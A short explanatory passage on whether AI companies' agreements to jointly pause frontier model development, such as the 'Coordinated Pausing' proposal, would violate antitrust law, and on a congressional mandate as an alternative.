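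The White House Accord wouldn't necessarily protect them either, because a president's signature on a voluntary agreement doesn't exempt companies from the law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices just because government officials knew about the scheme or tacitly approved of it.

A company can still delay a model on its own, and a rival can independently do the same. Companies can generally lobby together for regulation. They can also agree on technical safety standards, which courts tend to judge more leniently than agreements on price or output, as long as the standards aren't a cover for keeping competitors out.

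The legal risk depends heavily on the details. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop related research and notify the other developers, who would stop related work too and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. A warning about a specific danger is relatively easy to defend, but a promise by all the developers to stop whenever one of them receives such a warning looks more like an agreement to restrict output.

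The companies may not need such a promise if they are in a coordination game, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, delaying separately won't be enough. Congress could solve both the legal and the strategic problem by requiring every frontier developer to wait, as Amodei proposes. The companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another.
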